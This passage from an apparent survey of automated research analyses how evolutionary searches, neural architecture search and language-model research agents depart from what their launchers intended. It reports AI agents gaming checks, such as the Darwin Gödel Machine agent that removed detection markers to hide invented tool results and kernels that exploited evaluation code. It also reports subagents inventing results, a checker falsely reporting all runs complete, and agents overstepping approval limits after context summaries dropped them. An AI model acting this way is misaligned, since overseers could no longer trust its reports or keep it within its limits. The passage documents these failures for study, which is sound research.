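Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, and k is a constant. The long term in the formula is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first term rewards any strong output, including noise.

Layzell included that first term deliberately. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and when he had rewarded only the frequency and strength of real oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. To get it started, he had to reward something other than exactly what he wanted, so advice to specify the goal more exactly would not have helped him.

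Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, which no one had previously achieved by evolving circuits directly in hardware. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

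The radio was useless as an oscillator but valuable as research on how new senses evolve, so Layzell could reject it for one purpose and still publish it for the other. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes him describing his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor." The circuit had used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, and Bird and Layzell argue that it was only the second device ever to build a sensor in roughly the way that nature does.

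Whether the ten oscillators count as successes also depends on their purpose. Swapping the transistors in a typical one for supposedly identical parts changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Someone who wanted a working circuit on that bench could use them, but not someone who wanted a design to manufacture.

A robot experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues is harder to classify. Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and searched for ways to move a small box, expecting only clumsy pushes. The search found movements that struck the box and forced the gripper open, after which the gripper held the box firmly. This ruined the experiment if the aim was to see what an arm can do without gripping, but it was an excellent result if the aim was a robot that copes with damage.

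### Kernels that were fast only in the test

Newer systems replace random mutation with a language model that proposes changes to programs, and some, such as AlphaEvolve, evolve whole populations of programs this way. A model can make a large, sensible change in one step, which makes the search much more efficient. The search may also find a loophole in one step where random mutation would take many generations.

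In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. People wanted kernels that do the same calculation faster. The search rewarded kernels that passed a correctness check and ran quickly in a timing test. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

People outside Sakana found the problem. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that one Twitter user examined some of the kernels and that some turned out to be bogus. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, another user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced this to a subtle bug. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, and that this should have made the team stop and think.

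Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some of the correctness checks. In a statement that Hackster.io added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized and said it had strengthened the evaluation and was revising its paper. Sakana clearly did not endorse the result once it knew about the exploit, but it had already seen the scores and announced them. People therefore need to learn how a result works, as well as see it, to judge whether they endorse it.

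Programs have also exploited KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, in other work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several common exploits. Some programs call a ready-made routine instead of containing a new kernel, some contain a new kernel but never use it, and some do nothing and pass because of how the evaluation reuses memory. The first kind might suit a person who only wants faster code, but nobody would want a program that does nothing.

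The lab made its tests stricter, but stricter tests have not ended the problem. Wafer, a company that optimizes GPU code, reports in its *Case Study* (2026) that a kernel from its own agent appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, but it passed Wafer's existing checks. The team caught it only after adding a check that its output was repeatable.

### One perfect score and one honest solution

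*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent meant to improve its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one each round, favoring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own scaffold, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

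After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20% at the start. The system had made changes that a human developer would welcome. For example, the agent could now replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and it could try a problem several times and choose the best attempt.

A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, although the starting agent's similar scores on both sets suggest that the 50 tasks were not much easier. A drop like this is expected when a search picks the best of many noisy scores. The remaining gain is large, and some of the improvement carries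 over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, without ever having used that benchmark.

The same system produced a clear exploit in a smaller experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from making up tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results without running the tool, for example reporting that all tests had passed when it had run none. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. The highest possible score was 2, for an agent that never triggered the check and used tools every time it called the model.

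Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem, after earlier versions had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the output. The other scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to its code. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, although the instructions said not to change them, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

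A person who launched this run and took the top scorer would have received the agent that disabled the check. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during rewriting, and they report that exploits were more frequent when it was not hidden. Hiding it therefore helped, but it was not enough, because the check relied on logging code that the agents could edit. The archive of code changes was more useful here than the score, since anyone who reads the change behind the agent with the perfect score can see that the markers are missing.

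### Testing changes where the search cannot see

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a more recent system with stronger protection against misleading scores. The company Weco AI built it to improve the scaffold of a research agent. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on machine-learning and algorithm tasks within a fixed budget. The inner agent sees only a public score, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions do better on private data.

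Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and its grade on the private data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search that used only the public score would have accepted them.

The private grade had guided the search, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used. They compared it with the starting agent and with a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The ± figures are standard errors.

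| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

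The final agent clearly beats the human-designed one on programming contests, and the two are close on machine-learning competitions and research code. The weather forecasting result is the most surprising because the search included no tasks like it. In all three attempts, the final agent found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical methods. The other two agents found something comparable at most once. This result rests on a single task, but people launch these searches to get this kind of surprise.

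Weco also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task that the search had not used. It counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed, or lost over half of its speed-up, inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had asked the search to reduce it. The human-designed agent's rate was 39%, but with only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the difference between it and the final agent is three cases. The measure probably also counts some kernels that weren't hacks, since a kernel can lose its speed-up in training for other reasons. A person who used the final agent would still have to check every kernel, because about one in three failed.

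AIDE² also made an unrequested change to an evaluation. For one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single one failed, and the final agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues were understandably pleased that the system had repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But a search had changed how its own work was scored, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers. A rule against changing the evaluation would have blocked both changes. Without such a rule, someone has to read each change to tell whether it repairs the evaluation or exploits it.

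### How a case gets reported

One well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The agent with the perfect score shows that hiding the checking code and forbidding a change do not always prevent an exploit. The elbow-walking robot shows that an automated search can find something people wanted but believed impossible.

Cases like these cannot show how often exploits or welcome surprises occur in ordinary work, or in what proportion. Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose the ones they call "greatest hits." Nobody knows how many searches those 90 stories came from, and researchers whose searches went as expected had no story to send. Lehman and colleagues think, from experience rather than a count, that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

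Researchers also leave many failures unpublished. By convention, papers report only the final, successful experiments, so exploits that were fixed along the way usually go unmentioned. Exploits that nobody noticed also go unreported. The lens design in the same collection that was more than 20 meters thick and Wafer's kernel that ran 104 times too fast were obvious, but a kernel that wrongly appeared 20% faster might never have made anyone suspicious. Case reports therefore probably make exploits look more spectacular and easier to catch than they usually are.

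In announcing a laboratory for self-improving AI, Sakana AI lists agents that took shortcuts around their constraints and changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment. It calls such failures the central engineering problem in this work. It also reports that its ALE-Agent placed first against 804 human entrants in a programming contest, using an algorithm the agent had worked out for itself. The contest is strong evidence because Sakana did not write the test. Both accounts are useful, but companies have their own reasons to publish, and neither account gives the number of runs that went well or badly.

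A few of the cases include rates. Layzell got real oscillators from 10 of 20 runs, and AIDE²'s final agent produced 12 apparent hacks in 38 combinations. Each rate comes from a single setup, and the rates measure things too different to average meaningfully.

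## Measurements of AutoML and neural architecture search

Neural architecture search is one of the few kinds of automated research in which people can look up the right answer. For two small search spaces, NASBench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, researchers trained every possible network (423,624 in the first and 15,625 in the second) and published the accuracies, so anyone can run a search there and check how good its choice was. Most of the measurements below use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

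### One shared network in place of thousands

The first NAS systems trained each candidate network separately, which could take thousands of GPU-days. Weight sharing cut that to about one GPU-day. The pipeline first trains a single large network in which each candidate is one route, so candidates that use the same layer share its weights. For each batch of images, the software picks a route at random and adjusts only the weights along it.

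Next, the pipeline ranks candidates by running them with these borrowed weights on validation images. It then discards the weights and trains the highest scorer alone from scratch, often in a larger version than the one it ranked. DARTS, a well-known method, searches with eight stacked blocks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then trains a network of 20 blocks for 600 epochs.

The person who launches all this wants the network that will be most accurate once it is finished. Every stage works with a substitute for that:

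| Stage | What the person needs | What the pipeline uses |
|---|---|---|
| Train the shared network | Weights that reveal how good each candidate is | Weights that lower the average error of all candidates |
| Rank the candidates | Accuracy of each one trained alone | Accuracy with borrowed weights |
| Pick one | The best network for new images | The top score on one validation set |
| Retrain it alone | The network that won | Often a deeper version with much longer training |

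These substitutions are a deliberate form of specification drift. The designers made them to save computing time and described them openly, so the main concern is how much they change the result.

### How well the shared ranking predicts the real one

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured the second substitution directly. They took a space of only 32 small language networks and trained each one ten times on its own to establish the true order, which used about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then compared that order with the shared network's ranking, using Kendall's tau:

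τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The average tau over ten runs was −0.004. It was a little higher for image networks from NASBench-101, at 0.195, which means the shared network put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Tau was higher in smaller versions of the space, reaching 0.441 in the smallest, where fewer candidates shared the same weights.

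They then gave two search methods, ENAS and NAO, the true accuracies in place of the shared scores. ENAS's chance of beating a random search with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%, and NAO's from 62% to 92%. With the true accuracies, both methods could optimize for the person's objective quite well.

Some of the disagreement would exist even without weight sharing. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 32 networks twice, changing only the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The tau between the two sets of results was 0.48. Networks in that space are so similar in quality that they barely have a true order.

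But this does not explain most of the loss on NASBench-101. In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021) retrained a sample of its networks separately in different software and got a tau of 0.81 with the published accuracies, against about 0.2 under weight sharing. They also tested 14 common choices in building and training shared networks, and some did a lot of damage. For example, many networks rescale their internal signals using running averages. This is harmless in ordinary training, but in a shared network the averages mix signals from many different candidates. As a result, many candidates, including good ones, scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Many of them recovered when the averages were taken from the current batch of images instead.

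Shared rankings have improved since then. In *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) raised the tau of a standard method on NAS-Bench-201 from 0.75 to 0.81. They measured this on networks spread evenly over the range of accuracy, which are easier to rank than networks of similar accuracy. The network that the improved method picked reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% for the best available. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it reached 69.7%, almost four points below the best available network's 73.5%.

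Tau is an imperfect proxy for how good the chosen network is, because the search uses only the top of the ranking. Among the three existing methods that Jeon and colleagues started from, the one with the highest tau on CIFAR-10 picked the worst network, and the one with the lowest tau picked the best.

Two studies report strong agreement in some settings. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) compared 50 networks that estimate what students know and found rank correlations close to 1 on one of its main accuracy measures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, compared 150 networks on each of six hospital tasks. Their Spearman rank correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's, reached 0.96 for recommending drugs but only 0.41 on one measure of predicting readmission.

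The same shared network was therefore an excellent guide for one task and a poor one for another. Researchers can't tell which from the search score, so they have to train a sample of candidates separately to find out. By Li and colleagues' figures, training 150 candidates takes about 75 GPU-hours, while the search itself takes about one. A smaller sample would often be enough, but someone who chose weight sharing to save money has little incentive to pay for any separate training.

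### How DARTS filled networks with skip connections

DARTS (differentiable architecture search) trains the shared network and chooses among candidates at the same time. At each connection it runs all the possible operations at once and blends their outputs, giving each operation o a share of

exp(α_o) ÷ (sum of exp(α) over all the operations).

The software alternates between tuning the network's ordinary weights on training images and tuning the α values on validation images. When the search ends, it keeps the operations with the largest shares and deletes the rest.

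One of the operations DARTS can choose is a skip connection, which passes its input along unchanged and has no parameters to learn. A few skip connections help a deep network train, but a network made mostly of them has little capacity to learn. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS on four reduced search spaces with three image datasets each, and DARTS chose poor networks in all 12 cases. In three of the spaces, it chose skip connections for almost every connection. In the fourth, it could choose between a convolution (a standard image-processing operation) and random noise. On CIFAR-10, it chose noise for five of the eight operations in the main building block.

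These are the average test errors on CIFAR-10 over three runs:

| Operations on offer | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations per connection | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection or zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

Zela and colleagues also built a search space of just 81 networks and trained them all. DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. The shared network's validation error stayed low, so anyone watching it would have seen nothing wrong. Ordinary early stopping, which ends training when the validation score gets worse, can't help here because the search optimizes that score.

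Zela and colleagues' explanation centers on the final step, when DARTS deletes all but the largest ingredient of the blend it has tuned. This changes the network abruptly, and if the validation error rises steeply around the chosen blend, the network loses a lot of accuracy. They measured this steepness as the curvature of the validation error with respect to the α values. Across 24 networks in one space, this curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with the test error. Stopping the search when the curvature rose sharply lowered the average error in all 12 cases, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

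Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *DARTS-* that warning signs like this address the symptom and can reject good networks if the threshold is wrong. They argue that skip connections have an unfair advantage during the search, so they add an extra one alongside the candidates to keep that advantage from counting toward the choice.

Other designers controlled the number of skip connections more directly. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) found that three identical searches kept from two to four skip connections in the main block, so its method fixes the number in advance. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) tried removing skip connections from the search and putting them back by hand. Both changes give a person more control by taking a decision away from the search. This is sensible for someone who already knows roughly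 how many skip connections a good network needs, but it means the search can no longer discover that number.

By 2025, according to Jeon and colleagues, interest was shifting from DARTS-style methods to ones that train one route at a time, which need less memory. These methods still have a milder form of the bias. Jeon and colleagues looked at pairs of the better networks in NAS-Bench-201 that the shared network had ranked in the wrong order. The underrated network was the larger one in 76% of these pairs, compared with about 50% for an unbiased method. Jeon and colleagues' training method reduced the figure to 63%. Larger networks need more training to reach their best performance, so a short shared run favors networks that learn quickly, much as autoresearch's five-minute limit does.

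### Random search and the people behind the search space

Random search picks candidates without a strategy, so comparing it with a NAS method shows how much the method's strategy adds. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) used a version that stops training weak candidates early. It reached a 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, while the published figure for ENAS was 2.89%. DARTS still did better, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

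Yang and colleagues used an even weaker baseline that involved no search. They tested eight NAS methods on five image datasets, comparing the networks each method found with random networks from the same search space, trained the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the method's networks were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

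The training recipe mattered far more. The same kind of random networks gained over three points when Yang and colleagues replaced a basic recipe with one that trained wider networks for longer and altered the training images in various ways. They also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space. The networks' accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 97.6%. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately inferior set shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points.

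Search strategies now improve on random search more reliably, though still only slightly. Li and colleagues used language-model agents to propose networks, guided by results from other hospitals. When every method tested up to 30 candidates in the same shared network, theirs beat random search in all 12 combinations of hospital and task, but always by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Their search space holds at most 256 networks, so 30 random tries already cover more than a tenth of it. A search strategy might help more in a larger space.

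These results should reassure anyone who fears that NAS takes design out of human hands. People wrote the search space and the training recipe, and these determined most of the accuracy. They also set a minimum level of accuracy, since none of the 214 networks was bad. Someone who needed only 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could have run any search in that space, or skipped the search, and still reached it.

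Even so, people can influence a result without controlling it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the result should change to match the reasons of the people behind the system. The people who launch a search are often not the ones who designed its space and recipe, and the designers were mostly trying to do well on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that results varied more on the other datasets, and they suspect the cause is that the methods' settings had been tuned on CIFAR-10. Zela and colleagues saw something similar on the full DARTS search space. Their more robust version of DARTS was no better than the original on CIFAR-10 (2.95% error, against 2.91% for the original), but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 18.0%. A person who launches DARTS on new data is therefore relying on design decisions that suited someone else's problem.

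Control also requires knowing which decisions affect the result, and in which direction. A person who spent a week choosing operations for the DARTS space would have changed the result very little, while an afternoon spent on the training recipe could have improved accuracy by several points. Three of the four spaces where DARTS failed were natural subsets of the original space, and Zela and colleagues note that they should merely have been easier to search. Someone who removed options to make the search safer could instead have ended up with a network full of skip connections.

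Launchers could learn little from published records about what their systems could do. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 NAS papers from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Several came without search code, none reported its random seeds, and some did not document how the final network was tuned. Readers could not tell how much of a reported gain came from the search and how much from an expert's later adjustments. This makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because it requires someone to understand what the system can do as well as take responsibility for it.

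### What an equal score leaves open

Suppose a hospital uses AutoML to predict which patients have a disease, and tests two models on 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 belong to a larger group and 100 to a smaller one. The first model is right for 90% of each group. The second is right for 92% of the larger group and 72% of the smaller. Both are right for 900 patients, or 90%, so a pipeline that compares only accuracy would rank them equally.

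D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A request for two numbers that add up to ten is underspecified in the same way, because many pairs satisfy it. Something other than the request decides which answer comes back, and in machine learning that can be the random seed.

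Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which a model learns a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the labels, so the best-scoring model would use it, and retraining would reproduce the flaw. With underspecification, retraining with a new seed may produce a model with a different flaw, or none.

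To look for this, they retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details, such as the random seed, that barely affected the ordinary test score. They then ran stress tests, which check specific behavior that the ordinary test does not measure, such as accuracy within a subgroup or on distorted images. They found evidence of underspecification in every application, so a person who cares about some behavior has to test for it explicitly. If many models tie on accuracy, requiring good behavior as well need not make the model less accurate. In the hospital example, requiring equal accuracy in both groups does not lower overall accuracy.

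An architecture search can also return different architectures when it is repeated. Li and colleagues ran each of their searches five times, and on average the most frequently chosen architecture came up in only about two of the five runs. They did not stress-test the alternatives, so these may or may not behave differently in a hospital.

A search can also go wrong when the differences between scores are only noise. Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that choosing among models can overfit the criterion used to choose, just as training can overfit the training data. This usually inflates the winner's score, which does no harm if the winner is still the best choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measured how often this overfitting happens when software tunes a model's settings. The effect was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the settings that looked best did worse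 on new data than the default or the first ones tried.

Fresh held-out data can expose overtuning, but if it comes from the same source as the original data, it doesn't help with underspecification, because models that scored equally well before will probably do so again.

If the objective leaves out an aim, developers can add it. The hospital, for example, might tell AutoML to minimize the difference in accuracy between the two groups as well as the overall error. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) describes this approach as promising because experts in a field could state what they want to achieve and leave the method to the software. But it notes that optimizing an additional fairness metric does not by itself ensure fair outcomes.

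The hospital example shows two ways this could fail. A search that optimizes only for closing the gap could lower the larger group's accuracy to 72%, which would help neither group. Giving overall accuracy enough weight would prevent that. The second problem is in the data. If doctors had missed the disease more often in the smaller group, the records would list some sick patients as healthy, and a model could match those records equally well for both groups while still missing the same patients. More metrics based on the same records would not reveal this, so someone would have to know how the hospital made its diagnoses.

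## Run logs: research agents that departed from their instructions

The designers of weight-sharing NAS replaced full training with a substitute that took less compute, and said so in their papers. A research agent can make a similar substitution during a run, when the person who launched it isn't watching. The final score won't show this, but the logs often do, and they may also show what prompted it.

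### How a run loses an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A run that lasts for days produces more code, error messages and results than fit within that limit, by a wide margin, so the scaffold regularly replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent works without it unless it rereads the original text.

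*The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared summaries that kept the limits on what an agent was allowed to do with summaries that left them out. Agents never overstepped the limits when the summary kept them, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out. In one case, an agent had to restore a failed online service. Its summary kept the goal and mentioned an earlier version of the software to go back to, but dropped the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Summaries can easily omit prohibitions because the agent doesn't need them to make progress.

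An instruction can also be in a file that later stages don't read. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. Claude then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and copied the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the checker, so they didn't catch the mistake.

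People can reduce this kind of loss by making the agent reread its records. During the ten-week run in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the researchers stepped in to make the agent read the full research log at the start of every session, and had it keep a separate document that drew the findings together.

Rereading the instruction helps less when the agent still has it but hits an obstacle. If the specified method is slow or keeps crashing, the agent may build something simpler that runs. It may also fall back on habits from its training data, such as using a popular library after a person told it to use another.

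### Four projects, three failures

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw all of these problems in a pipeline meant to go from a research idea to a finished paper. Six agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked in sequence to generate an idea, turn it into testable hypotheses, plan the experiments, evaluate the output, decide what to revise, and outline the paper. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. The agents shared a folder of files, and each chose which ones to read.

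Trehan and Chopra took four ideas through this pipeline:

| Project | What the idea called for | What the pipeline produced |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the card game Hanabi | Players that work out how an unfamiliar partner communicates | Simplified prototypes, abandoned during implementation |
| Planning in an unpredictable world | A tree search trained together with a model of the world | A simpler planner, tested on a game too easy to tell the methods apart |
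| World models that learn from a vision model | A new training signal, compared with an existing system called Dreamer | A copy of Dreamer that performed 95% below established results |
| Jailbreak detection | A detector that looks for inconsistent answers | A paper on why the detector fails, accepted at a conference |

The planning project is the clearest example of implementation drift. The idea was to combine a world model with a tree search and train them together. The world model would predict what happens after each action, allowing for chance, and the search would explore branching sequences of possible actions. Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but its training program fed in many at once. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps and was hitting the cloud service's time limits.

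Claude Code treated the slow run as an error and rewrote the training program around an actor-critic method, a standard approach where one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The new version dropped the tree search that the project was supposed to test. Claude Code explained that it "preserved the project's core 'joint optimization' idea while being vastly more efficient." That was partly true, since the remaining parts still trained together.

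The pipeline's evaluation agent caught the switch, called the method's name a misnomer, and said the change should be documented. It also found that both the new method and the baseline had avoided every catastrophe in the test game, so the experiment could not have shown which was better even with the right code. The plan was partly at fault, because outside researchers had warned of high computing demands and the planning stage never addressed them.

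In the vision project, several small departures together kept the code from testing the proposed idea. The prompt mentioned "modern ML practices," so the coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a newer software library instead of using the original code. The rewritten version passed rewards of zero to the part that learns to judge actions, so that part had nothing to learn. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the component it was meant to train. Some of these were plain bugs, but they affect the person who launched the run in the same way as implementation drift, because the results are still presented as a test of the idea.

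In the Hanabi project, the agent kept installing an outdated game library despite instructions to use an alternative. Even after switching to the right library, it would misread an unrelated error as a library problem and switch back.

The jailbreak project set out to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The detector would ask the model the same thing several times and treat widely varying answers as a sign of an attack. After an early test failed, the revision agent changed the aim from building the detector to explaining why it doesn't work. The resulting paper reports that the detector missed 85–98% of harmful prompts, mainly because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time, which the detector treats as normal behavior. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48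 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

People had more influence on this success than the word "autonomous" suggests. Trehan and Chopra picked the idea because it looked feasible, noticed faulty output that the agents had missed, and toned down drafts that overstated the results. They also changed the pipeline between projects, so nobody can tell which change helped. They stopped most failed experiments themselves instead of passing them to the revision agent, so it is unclear whether the pipeline could have recovered on its own. The project shows that this kind of pipeline can produce a sound paper with some help, but four attempts, of which one succeeded, are too few to estimate how often.

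### Two unpublished questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more time, more money and a stricter judge. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. In this setup, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the reviewer has spent months on the same problem.

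One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to raise an alarm when a certain kind of model for tabular data (data in rows and columns) becomes less accurate on new data. Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and separate GPU credit.

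The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, and the alarm paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand." Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded no such signal could work.

In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen one of the main problems, which was that agents settled on an approach too early. To prevent this, they barred the agent from starting to write its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent, a separate agent that the main one can call on, rated its exploration as sufficient. In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In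 the alarm run, the agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

Kirgis and colleagues say that the agents acknowledged the rules about exploration and later ignored them. But the rules let an agent finish early if a subagent approved, so an agent with that approval had technically followed them. In that case, the problem was a gap in the specification, because the researchers wanted a long exploration but let an AI system decide when it had been long enough. A subagent running on the same model would probably share the main agent's low standard.

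Other departures are easier to classify as instruction drift. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Both also exceeded the abstract length limit. The researchers gave each agent one credit for a paid review service and told it to use the service, but only one did. They also encouraged the agents to use their whole budget, but both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

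The research itself drifted more gradually. Both agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, and the one reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." In their final reports, both agents gave too much weight to the verdict of an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

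### What the agents did well

The same agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced formatted papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the runs, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but none of the agents did.

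The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, although seven of the collaborators had expected selective reporting. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible overall score, still called the paper's honesty commendable.

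An agent can report its experiments honestly and still fail to do what the person asked. The person who launched the alarm run wanted a working alarm but got a well-documented paper about failed attempts, with a conclusion that went far beyond the evidence. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues used the term only for papers that score highly by presenting an attractive but unsupported result, and these papers did not do that.

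### Was the scaffold to blame?

The model may not have caused the drift alone, because the fault in OpenClaw crashed sessions. After each crash, the researchers had the scaffold restart the agent and point it to its project files with a short note about the error. The agent lost its accumulated context each time, which happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two runs had similar problems despite the different number of restarts. That is reasonable for the quality of the research but less convincing for instruction drift, because an agent could lose track of a rule at any restart, and even the personality run had five.

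A rerun of the alarm question helps to separate the two explanations. It used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and supplied nearly all of the same instructions in a file that the agent read on every turn. The agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. Its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices. This time the agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did improve on the earlier run by finding a real dataset that had changed in the relevant way, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. In this one run, then, keeping the instructions in view was not enough to fix the weak research.

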